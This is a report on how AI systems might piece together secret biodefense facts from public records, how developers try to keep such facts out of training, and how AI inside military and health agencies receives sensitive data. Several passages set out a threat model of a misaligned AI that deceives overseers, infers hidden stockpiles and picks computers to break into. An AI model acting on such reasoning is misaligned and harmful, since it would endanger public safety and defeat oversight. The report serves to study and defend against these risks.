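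The requests were surprisingly explicit. Many were for technology to detect American vessels on and under the sea. One described a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. A related study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used 2,857 contract award notices to identify 1,560 organizations that had won AI-related work from the PLA, and examined closely the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

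Probasco and colleagues think the PLA published so much because it wanted bids from companies that had never worked with it. American health agencies advertise for a similar reason. Taking the Chinese notices offline later did not undo the disclosure, because the researchers had kept the contents.

This work shows that AI can piece together a military's priorities from thousands of scattered notices, but not that it can find what a military has decided to hide. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents and found no requests for major weapons systems, which presumably went through other channels. A biodefense program that never advertised for suppliers would give them much less to analyze.

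The PLA wants to do this kind of analysis too. Several of the requests were for software to collect news and social media posts from around the world and predict events from them.

### How clues add up

Bayes' rule, from probability theory, shows how several weak clues can add up to strong evidence. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an AI system thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a hidden stockpile, or odds of 1 to 9. It then finds a clue, perhaps an unexplained item in a budget, that is three times as likely to appear if the stockpile exists as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds triple to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Four independent clues of this strength, including the first, would multiply the original odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, making them 81 to 9, a probability of 90%.

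The clues have to be independent. If all four repeat the same company announcement, they count as one clue and the correct answer is 25%. Repeats are easy to mistake for separate clues in American biodefense, because a contract can appear in the supplier's filing, then in an analyst's note and then in the trade press. An AI system that counted each of these separately would be much too confident.

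A government could also plant decoys, which are traces of programs that don't exist. Suppose the unexplained budget item appears in 60% of cases with a stockpile and 20% of cases without one, which gives the ratio of three. If decoys raise the second figure to 40%, the ratio drops to 1.5. Four such clues then multiply the odds by only about 5.1, and the probability comes to 36%.

| Case | Starting probability | Clues multiply the odds by | Final probability |
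|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent clues | 10% | 81 | 90% |
| Four clues that repeat one source | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| Four independent clues weakened by decoys | 10% | about 5.1 | 36% |
| Four independent clues, less likely stockpile | 1% | 81 | 45% |

In the last row, the same evidence leaves the system at 90% or 45%, depending on its starting guess. There is no agreed way to choose that guess for a secret program.

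Whether the government should want the probability to be low depends on what it is hiding. In the earlier example, a defense cut an attack's chance of success from 60% to 10%. An AI system that assigns a 90% probability to the defense would estimate the attack's chance of success at 15%, while one that assigns 36% would estimate it at 42%. If the stockpile is real, decoys that cast doubt on its existence make an attack look more attractive.

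Decoys make more sense for hiding a location. If a government announced its stockpile and also rented similar empty warehouses, an attacker would still believe the stockpile existed but wouldn't know which building to target. Congress would have to pay for the empty buildings, though, and their paperwork would have to be consistent with everything else an AI system could check it against. False records would also mislead the auditors who are supposed to notice when a real warehouse is badly run.

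### What missing records reveal

A gap in the published record can also be a clue. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside cause. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals to see how other scientists had reacted. He found no reaction, and he noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working in secret on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

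Flyorov was right that American physicists were holding back papers on fission, as they had agreed to do in 1940. His letter was only one reason the Soviet Union started its own program, because Soviet spies had already sent reports from Britain.

He could deduce this because he knew what the journals should have contained. He could have inferred nothing from the silence of people who had never published on fission. An AI system can do the same on a larger scale by comparing this year's budget with every earlier one and listing the items that have disappeared.

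An agency that stops publishing a figure can draw attention to what it wants to protect. For example, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response publishes how many doses of vaccine adjuvant it holds. Suppose it left out that figure next year, and that an agency hiding a change is nine times as likely to do this as one that isn't. A reader who had thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden change would now put it at 50%.

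The agency could avoid this by withholding every quantity at once. Readers could then infer nothing about adjuvant in particular from the missing figure, although they would still know when the policy changed. British ministers do something similar when they decline in general to discuss medicines held against a deliberate attack. Withholding every quantity would also deprive the public of the harmless figures. In the US, the policy would still leave gaps, because the agency does not control what its suppliers tell their investors.

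Silence often has an ordinary explanation. The agency's latest five-year plan for medical countermeasures came out more than two years after the previous one, but federal agencies often miss deadlines, so the delay is weak evidence of concealment. Flyorov had a stronger clue because so many prominent scientists had stopped publishing on the same subject.

### The American plan to monitor a treaty with AI

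Governments may soon want AI systems to search for secret biological programs. On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that the US would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, and promised a new "AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, 2025).

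The US government has said little about how this would work. The flyer for its December event in Geneva, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised AI's potential to help implement, verify and enforce the treaty. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a skeptical post on the arms-control blog The Trench, reports that Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and help countries fill in their annual declarations, but did not mention AI when he discussed verification itself. The US submitted no working paper to explain the plan.

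Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, lists scanning open sources for hints of covert weapons programs as one possible use of AI verification. He also reports that some experts think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* concludes that AI can't create a verification system that the convention's members haven't agreed to, but could help them compare the information they already share. Members had not agreed on a system as of September 2026. Verification was still on the agenda of a working group with five days of negotiation left before its final report, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a post by the nonprofit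 Nuclear Threat Initiative.

If somebody builds a system to detect secret weapons programs, it would read the same kinds of traces that a secret defense leaves, such as research papers and records of laboratory purchases. It could mistake the defense for a weapons program, and it would gather those traces in one place for an AI to read. A government can't easily support this monitoring while hiding its own laboratory work from AI systems.

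### Reasons to doubt the guesses

Mosaic inference depends on the quality of the records, and records on biodefense are messy. Extended expiry dates can distort an estimate of the stockpile, and budget figures often describe what an agency hoped to buy rather than what it bought. Such errors can all bias an estimate in the same direction, in which case collecting more records doesn't correct it.

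An AI system that looks for many hidden programs will also flag many that don't exist. Suppose it considers 1,000 possible programs, of which ten exist. If it correctly flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, its list will contain nine real programs and about 50 false ones. Only about 15% of the programs it flags are real, even though each test seemed quite accurate.

The system then has no easy way to tell which guesses are true. Lermen and colleagues could score most of their agent's guesses because they had the answers. An AI system that suspects a hidden stockpile can't look up the answer, and if it acts on a wrong guess, its attack may fail and expose it. But it might not need to be sure. Although a list of 59 suspicious programs is a poor basis for an attack, it is useful for choosing which computers to break into. Inference is more dangerous when the system has another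 way to get the secret and only needs to know where to look.

No one seems to have published a test of mosaic inference on biodefense. A government could run one fairly cheaply because it already knows the answers. It could give an AI system only public records, ask it to estimate quantities or locations that officials withhold, and have cleared staff score the results. The government would have to run the test on isolated computers and keep the scores secret, since a list of correct guesses would be as sensitive as the facts.

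## Can facts about defenses be kept out of a model's training?

An AI system can only piece together facts that it has learned or can look up. Developers choose the text their models learn from, so they could leave out pages about biodefense. Researchers have tested this on other subjects, and it works better than most ways of removing knowledge after training. But it doesn't prevent a model from reading the omitted facts later.

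### Where the idea comes from

The first proposals to leave subjects out of a model's training were aimed at dangerous technical knowledge. A model that has never read about a harmful technique will be worse at explaining it, and most users won't miss the material. A forum essay, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, extends the idea to AI safety research. To deceive its overseers, a misaligned model would need to know that it is a model in training, how training works, and how people try to catch such models. The essay argues that a model could hardly work all of this out from scratch, so developers should remove the documents that explain it.

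One objection is that safety researchers want help from AI systems, which need to know the field to provide it. The essay proposes training a model without material about the field, testing it, and teaching it the field only if it passes. Some information, such as the exact tests, would stay hidden even from models that pass. Another objection is that a very capable AI could infer whatever was missing. The essay concedes this may be true, but argues that the proposal takes little enough effort to be worth trying anyway.

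The proposal only partly applies to biodefense. The essay estimates that leaving out two discussion forums and the research papers on machine learning would remove about 80% of the material on AI safety. But facts about biological defenses are scattered across budgets, company filings, drug labels and the trade press, so developers would have to search for them page by page. The objection about helpers is also stronger for biodefense, because vaccine companies and health agencies want AI systems that know the subject well.

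The biggest difference is between skills and facts. A model that doesn't know the size of a stockpile can learn it from one line of text, which takes only one successful search. A skill like virology can't be learned from a single page, so a model that lacks it may go on lacking it for a long time.

### Filtering before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that knew little about subjects close to biological weapons but were otherwise normal. The researchers, mostly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, measured the models' knowledge of those subjects with a public test of fairly harmless facts.

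Their filter had two stages. A language model first listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects, and software searched the training text for those terms. About 92% of documents passed this check. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained to judge whether a document was really about the unwanted subjects. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, which was about 8% of the main training text.

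They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance on the unwanted subjects. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models, which means training them further on a smaller set of text. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. That was more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods could withstand. But the researchers point out that it is still a small amount of training, since each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. They think collecting good text for such an attack would be harder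 than paying for the computing. An attacker would have little trouble collecting the text for a fact about a stockpile, because such a fact fits in a sentence.

The most important result for biodefense came from an "open-book" test. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract, so filtering had removed information from the models but not their ability to use it when someone supplied it. A filtered model that finds a page on vaccine stocks should be able to use that too.

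The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. They had a language model write wrong versions of the biology documents and mixed these into the training text. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often increased the filtered models' scores. The essay on safety research had suggested a similar fallback, training on "plausible but subtly wrong" material, but on this evidence, planting false facts about defenses in training data doesn't look promising.

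### Removing single lines

Removing whole documents from the training data works poorly for biodefense, because it could discard hundreds of harmless pages of a federal budget to remove one sensitive line. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests a finer method, in which a classifier marks individual tokens and training skips them or replaces them with a blank.

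One study filtered medicine out of models' training data while trying to preserve their knowledge of biology. The filtering had a greater effect on larger models. In the largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, blanking out medical tokens set back the learning of medicine as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of only about 30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

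One of these models told a user that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria." That answer was a success for the experiment, but if developers removed everything near the subject of smallpox drugs from the training data, doctors who asked an AI system about those drugs in an outbreak might get similarly wrong answers.

A narrow filter, by contrast, misses some of the text it should remove. Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Removing more text could compensate for the errors, but it made the model worse at other subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off in the classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, which catches 98% of the documents it should, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

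Whether 98% is good enough depends on how many pages mention a fact. Suppose a filter independently misses each of those pages with a 2% chance. If only one page mentions the fact, the filter will almost certainly remove it. If 200 pages do, four will get through on average, and the chance that none does is less than 2%. Models often fail to learn a fact from a few mentions, so four might not matter. But Rathi and Radford worry that sufficiently large models could learn dangerous skills from the few examples that a filter misses, and a fact should be easier to learn than a skill.

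Shilov and colleagues designed a method that tolerates such mistakes better. They reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. Training on text labeled with that subject changes only the reserved part, which the researchers set to zero at the end. What the model learns from unlabeled text on the subject tends to end up there too. When they tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, their method lost effectiveness more slowly than ordinary filtering, which weakened quickly once even a little Spanish got through. In a second test, on Wikipedia, the method needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. The models in both tests had at most 254 million parameters, so nobody knows how well the method would work in a commercial model thousands of times larger.

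All of these methods require somebody to tell the developer what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues needed thousands of example documents to build their word list. A government that wanted developers to filter out its secrets would have to describe those secrets to many companies, and the descriptions would be worth stealing. It could instead ask developers to remove a whole subject, such as everything about medical stockpiles. This would reveal less but would also remove the public facts that might deter an attack.

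### Removing knowledge after training

If a fact is already in a model, a developer can try to remove it, which researchers call unlearning. A widely used method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The developer collects text on the subject the model should forget and text on subjects it should retain knowledge of. Further training scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted text, while keeping that activity roughly the same for everything else.

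This is much cheaper than training a new model, but it mostly hides the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text they needed to restore a model's performance on biology:

| How the researchers removed biology | Text needed to restore performance (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
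| Reserving part of the model and erasing it | 92 million |

Rathi and Radford found a similar difference with medicine. In their largest models, undoing RMU took about one-thirteenth as much text as undoing the removal of individual tokens.

Further training can also reverse such removal by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method called circuit breaking, which also scrambles the model's internal activity on unwanted text. When they trained those models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly failed, while models trained on filtered data still lacked the unwanted knowledge. Companies often train models further on their own documents, so a company could restore a hidden fact without meaning to.

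Circuit breaking did have one advantage over filtering, because the protected models did badly on the open-book test even when the supplied text contained the answer. Models with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one. But every model failed when the researchers combined further training with supplied text. Blocking the use of supplied text would also make a model useless to anyone who needed help with a report on the subject.

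For biodefense, unlearning makes most sense as a repair after a leak. If an agency accidentally published a list of warehouses and a developer had already trained a model on it, unlearning might make the list harder to extract from the model. It wouldn't change copies that people had already downloaded.

### Marker strings and opt-outs

Authors who want to keep a page out of training have two main tools, and both depend on the developer's cooperation. The first is a canary string, a long, unique sequence of characters that an author puts in a document. Developers search their training text for the string and drop any document that contains it.

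Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how often developers exclude marked documents from training. Even if they always did, a marker protects only the copies that carry it, and people who summarize a marked report in the news or discuss it on social media won't normally include the marker. Research on AI safety has already spread this way. In 2025 Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, an invented company from experiments that Anthropic's researchers had helped to run and publish. If a developer's experiments can end up in its own model by accident, a health agency can't expect much control over whether its reports do too.

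The second tool, a file called robots.txt, covers a whole website. It tells automated crawlers which pages they may copy, but they can ignore it. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of using disguised crawlers to read sites that had told it to stay out. Perplexity disputed this. Some sites now make each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it can load a page. The maintainers of Anubis, a tool that does this, found that one group of crawlers had started solving the puzzles.

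A login page is stronger, because the crawler never receives the text. But it would also keep out the suppliers, doctors and reporters for whom agencies publish most of these records. Neither tool would affect the private websites that already copy federal notices. Markers and opt-outs take little effort to add, and they could keep obscure new documents out of some models, but they are too weak to justify publishing anything an agency would otherwise withhold.

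### What the remaining clues can reveal

A filter that removed every explicit statement of a fact from the training data could still leave clues to it. A model might combine those clues during training and infer the fact without being asked to.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave the first demonstration in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and five places identified only by numbers, such as "City 50337". One of the places was Paris. The training text never named it, and the researchers used only cities at least 2,000 kilometers away so that no single distance would reveal the answer. They wrote about 5,000 statements for each place and added small errors to the distances.

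Afterwards they asked the model which city each number stood for, without showing it any of the distances. It gave the correct name 56% of the time on average. It could also use the answer. When they asked which food was common in the unnamed city and offered foods from neighboring countries as alternatives, it gave the correct food an average probability of 57%.

The model did not write out any reasoning. When an AI system combines documents during a task, a developer can at least check which documents it opened and what it wrote. Here the combining happened inside the model's weights, and a filter or human reader had no sentence about Paris to find.

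The ability was unreliable, however. GPT-3.5 could work out simple arithmetic rules from examples, but it struggled with slightly more complicated ones and did poorly when the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed rules. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to show this ability in situations that mattered for safety, which would require much more complicated inferences.

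Their training text was also unusually helpful, because it was thousands of short statements about the same few places. Web training data might include only a few dozen pages about deliveries of one drug, among billions of others. That should make the inference harder, although Treutlein and colleagues note that the variety of ordinary training text might help in some ways.

A later experiment, reported in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025), split the clues between training and use. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of the chatbots' replies. One chatbot, Pangolin, always answered in German, another gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and the third used words that began with vowels. The researchers then showed each model sample replies as if the model had written them, and asked the model its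 name.

The larger model, GPT-4o, could identify Pangolin but mostly failed with the other two. After reading replies full of words that began with vowels, it was even less likely to give the right name. The smaller model struggled with all three. Both models were better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot.

This arrangement is closer to what might happen with a real secret. A model could learn a defense program's purpose from public sources during training and, once deployed, process an unlabeled invoice from that program. To recognize the program, it would have to connect the invoice with what it learned in training. GPT-4o did this only in the easiest of three cases, but it is an old model now.

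*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes other tests of the same general ability. In one, researchers fine-tuned models to keep choosing the riskier option, and some of the models then described themselves as risk-takers. All of these experiments used small sets of training text designed for the purpose, so they leave open whether the much stronger models of 2026 could work out a hidden fact from ordinary web pages. Treutlein and colleagues' method would suit a test on invented stockpiles, which would avoid putting real ones at risk.

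### Getting every developer to comply

A filter hides a fact only from the models whose developers use it, and developers differ a lot in what they filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content from a new model's training text, but leaves filters for specific harms to the future. Anthropic says that it used several filtering methods for Claude Sonnet 5.5, "including deduplication and classification", but outsiders can't tell from this which subjects it removed. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered harmful content, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. A government that asked for a biodefense filter would need a way to verify that developers had applied it.

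Developers may also have commercial reasons to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) examined the usual practice of removing low-quality web pages before training and found that, with enough computing, it was best not to filter at all, because large models can extract useful information even from very noisy text. The paper did not study filtering for secrecy, and a developer would lose almost nothing by removing only a few thousand pages about stockpiles. But if companies stop removing low-quality pages, more copies of old notices and press releases will end up in training.

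A government could require filtering by law, but it couldn't easily impose that on foreign developers or apply it to models already released.

Even if every developer complied, a model with a search tool could look up what the filter had removed. A developer could block its models from opening certain pages, but it would then have another list to write and keep secret, and the block would apply only to tools the developer controls. Filtering is therefore most effective for models without web access.

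Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could give the public a filtered model and let approved users have a complete one. That would help against human attackers, who mostly use the public version. It would help less if the danger is the AI itself, because the people with the most sensitive documents would be using the complete model.

### How long does training lag behind publication?

Even without a filter, a new fact takes time to get into a model's weights, because developers stop collecting training text at a date called the training cutoff and release the model later. This delay applies to every developer, and nobody has to agree to it.

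Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists a training cutoff of May 2026 and a release date of July 24, 2026. The company gives a cutoff of August 2025 and a release date of November 24, 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and an earlier edition of that page give the cutoffs for its other models. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), an unofficial compilation, lists both dates for OpenAI's models.

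| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | March 2024 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | May 2024 | 7 months |
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | April 2025 | 10 months |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | March 2025 | May 2025 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | November 2025 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 5 months |
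| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2 months |

The gap between a model's training cutoff and its release is the shortest possible delay, because it applies to a fact published just before the cutoff. A fact published just after the cutoff can only enter a later model. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on text up to January 2026. A page published on February 1 could first have entered Opus 5, which was released almost six months later. A page published at the end of May could also have entered Opus 5, with a delay of less than two months. If pages appear at a steady rate, the average delay for pages new to Opus 5 is about four months.

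OpenAI's delay used to be longer. Something published in the summer of 2024, after GPT-4.1's cutoff, could have reached GPT-5 only in August 2025, 10 to 14 months later. The delay seems to have shortened since then. The June 2026 compilation already included GPT-5.5 with a cutoff of December 2025, so that model was released at most about six months after its cutoff. Two to six months is a reasonable estimate for the leading models of 2026, but it is based on only a few releases.

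The real delay can be longer than this, because a fact from the last few months of training text may be in the weights but hard for the model to recall. Anthropic says that Opus 4.5's knowledge is reliable only up to May 2025, three months before its training cutoff. The delay can also be shorter, because developers use a new model internally before they release it. An AI system that turned against its developer might therefore have the fact earlier than the public dates suggest.

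A delay of a few months can still protect facts that expire quickly, such as a temporary shortage or the date of a shipment, though even then it may be too short. For example, SIGA's May 2026 announcement of a TPOXX delivery due by the end of September could have been in the training text for Opus 5, which came out two months before that deadline. Stockpile sizes change more slowly, so a four-month-old estimate is usually still useful.

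The protection lasts longer for a model that cannot search. Anthropic doesn't plan to retire Opus 5 before July 24, 2027, and by then anything it learned in training will be at least about 14 months old. An organization that ran such a model on isolated computers and gave it only the documents it needed could withhold newer developments from it for as long as it stayed in use.

The delay also applies to facts that a government wants AI systems to have. If the government announced a much larger stock of vaccines tomorrow, a model without a search tool would still base its plans on the old one, and the new stock wouldn't deter it. The government could ask developers to add the announcement to the standing instructions that their models receive with every task.

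## What happens when AI systems work inside the organizations that build the defenses?

An AI system that works inside a vaccine company can receive an unpublished fact on the day an employee types it, whereas a published fact takes months to enter a model's training. Filtering public text doesn't prevent this, because the system receives the fact through its work. A government that wants to keep a secret therefore needs to know where such systems are already in use, and whether information one instance reads can reach the others.

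### AI on the Pentagon's networks

The US military is the best-documented case. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with technology companies to run their AI on its classified networks. Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* counts seven companies, while Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* lists eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The counts differ because the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours after its first press release, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

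The agreements cover both networks that hold Secret data and the military's most highly classified systems. Some of the contracts were not yet final in May, and the Pentagon didn't say when the models would be available. The list therefore shows which companies had permission but doesn't establish that their models were in use.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic provides better evidence that the military uses AI. Claude was running on classified networks when the two disagreed over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. By September, about 90% of that work had moved to other companies' models, according to the Pentagon's research chief, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The military replaced one supplier within months but kept using AI.

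The Pentagon runs GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. It had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents by July (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and officials want to extend it to higher classification levels.

The people who make the models can also receive information from the government. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all provide for sharing information in both directions, and the companies may receive briefings, datasets and plans. A later amendment lets OpenAI place its engineers with military commands. The government blacked out much of the text, so outsiders can't tell which subjects the sharing covers. Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in July that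 the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the contracts' safeguards against misuse.

AI may soon help decide what is secret. On October 5, Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI tools that classify and declassify documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Officials have a reason to want these tools, since the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, in which an official first declares something secret. A record of those decisions could reveal what the military most wants to hide.

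### How much of this is biodefense?

None of these announcements mentions biodefense. The Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program belongs to the same department, so its staff presumably have access to many of the same tools, but no public document seems to confirm it.

The clearest report of AI in military biodefense comes from The Washington Post in August 2026. According to UNN's summary, *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, a former health official who led the accelerated development of COVID-19 vaccines is helping the Pentagon use AI to develop protection against pandemics and biological warfare. Specialists are analyzing billions of possible changes to antibodies to prepare for new coronaviruses. The Post also reported that OpenAI had briefed the White House and about six federal agencies on biological threats, but those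 briefings don't show that the agencies gave OpenAI's models any secrets.

In an earlier project of this kind, a team led by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with Pentagon support, used machine learning and supercomputers to redesign a COVID-19 antibody that had stopped working against the Omicron variant. The team described the work in *Nature* in 2024.

Software for designing antibodies is a limited threat to secrecy. It works on the sequences and shapes of proteins, so it may contain all the details of a promising antibody without any information about how many doses a factory can make. A language model that drafts the project's progress reports could have access to both the antibody's details and the factory's capacity.

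Red Queen Bio, a startup that develops defenses against biological threats, is another confirmed case of a biodefense organization using an AI developer's model in its work. OpenAI led its $15 million funding round in 2025. That December the two companies reported that GPT-5 had suggested improvements to a common laboratory procedure and that Red Queen's scientists had tested them, though this was a harmless task that the companies chose to publish. OpenAI has also invested in Valthos, which builds software to identify biological threats and adapt countermeasures to them. An investment doesn't give OpenAI's models access to a company's files, and neither startup has published a full account of which AI systems can read its files.

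The evidence for health agencies is more general. The FDA introduced an AI assistant, Elsa, in June 2025, and HHS gave its employees access to ChatGPT that September. Someone at HHS has probably used AI for a document about the national stockpile, but that is a guess based on ordinary office behavior. OpenAI also agreed in 2025 to install a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists from three nuclear weapons laboratories. All three do some biodefense research, but the announcement doesn't establish that biodefense staff use the model for secret work.

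AI helps design some biological defenses, and language models are common in the institutions involved in that work. It is unknown whether the models routinely read those institutions' biodefense secrets.

### Training a model on secrets

Until now, models on classified networks could read secret documents but not learn from them, which has been an important protection.

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Pentagon officials were discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of the model would be trained on the data inside an accredited data center. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials planned to test the idea first on unclassified material,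 such as commercial satellite images.

If the Defense Department trains AI models on classified data, the public versions of those models would not learn anything from it. The danger is leaks inside the government. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* reports that Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared by the whole department could reveal secrets to staff without the right clearance.

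His warning matters a great deal for compartments, which restrict a secret to a named group even among cleared people. Administrators can lock a folder so that only 40 people may open it, but they can't restrict a single fact in a model's weights that way, and attempts to remove a fact after training mostly hide it. If someone includes the report on an antiviral factory in the training data, every instance of the military model may from then on contain information about how much the factory produces, including the instances that help with payroll.

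A separate model for each compartment would solve this, at some expense. Facilities for building such models seem to be in development. In July the contractor Leidos and the cloud company CoreWeave offered classified services for training and adjusting models, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions*. It isn't publicly known whether anyone has trained a large language model on classified biodefense documents.

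### One figure in three workplaces

Suppose a factory can make 40,000 courses of an antiviral drug a month, and the government wants to keep that number secret. (The factory and the number are invented.) An instance that sees the number could pass it on through four channels, and the risk from each depends on where the instance works:

| Channel | Isolated classified system | Contractor's business account | Public chatbot |
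|---|---|---|---|
| Logs reused for training | Only for models trained inside | Normally barred by contract | Often allowed unless the user opts out |
| Shared memory and files | Within the network | Across the company's workspace | Within one account, or on a public link |
| Search queries | None leave the network | Visible to the search provider | Visible to the search provider |
| Traces in ordinary output | Visible to cleared readers | Visible to whoever gets the output | Visible to whoever gets the output |

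An analyst on the classified system asks for a summary of a report that contains the number. The AI instance writes the summary and the session ends. The network probably keeps a log for security officers, but the log can't reach the company that made the model unless a person carries it out.

Other AI instances on the same network are more of a concern. If an analyst saves a summary of compartmented work in a shared folder, any agent with permission to search the folder can read it. A badly configured search tool could then expose the information outside its compartment even if the model doesn't misbehave. It is safest to give each instance only the permissions of the person it is working for and to erase its notes when the job is finished.

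The factory's owner also has to know how much the factory can produce, and its planners might use an ordinary business account with an AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't train on business customers' conversations by default, so a contract, rather than a physical barrier, keeps the capacity figure out of the next model. Inside the owner's workspace, an assistant that searches email and shared files could still show the figure to an employee in another department.

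The contractor could more safely use the cloud that Amazon opened in June 2026 for companies' classified work (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). But this helps only if the government has classified the drug's output figure and the company has cleared staff. The firm that prints the drug's boxes can estimate the output from its orders, but it probably has no cleared staff, and its estimate probably isn't classified.

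One careless employee can expose sensitive biodefense information by entering it into a public chatbot. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of the main US civilian cybersecurity agency had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. Major developers may train on consumers' conversations unless users opt out, so information entered this way could end up in a later model.

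A model isn't very likely to learn the contents of one pasted document through training, since models often fail to learn a fact that appears only once in their training data. A conversation that becomes public is a greater risk, because any instance with a search tool could read it without being trained on it. In 2025, search engines listed some ChatGPT conversations that users had made shareable, until OpenAI withdrew the option.

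Developers can delete sensitive passages from conversations before training on them. That should work for a number that appears openly, but it may not remove everything that passes from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, which they filtered to remove anything suspicious. A second model trained on the lists came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or closely matched weights. It concerned preferences rather than facts, so it doesn't show that a factory's output could pass between models this way. But it does suggest that developers can't detect everything a model will learn from the logs by reading them.

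### What an agent's searches give away

A contractor's agent may need both private files and the web. Someone might ask it to compare the antiviral factory with its competitors, and it might then search for other plants that make 40,000 courses a month. The search company would then have the number, and if an earlier search named the drug, it could work out what the number refers to.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk with 1,001 research tasks. Most of the tasks required an agent to combine information from an invented company's private documents and a fixed collection of web pages. Each question depended on the answer to an earlier one, so that private facts would tend to shape the searches. A second AI system, the observer, saw only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to work out what the private documents contained.

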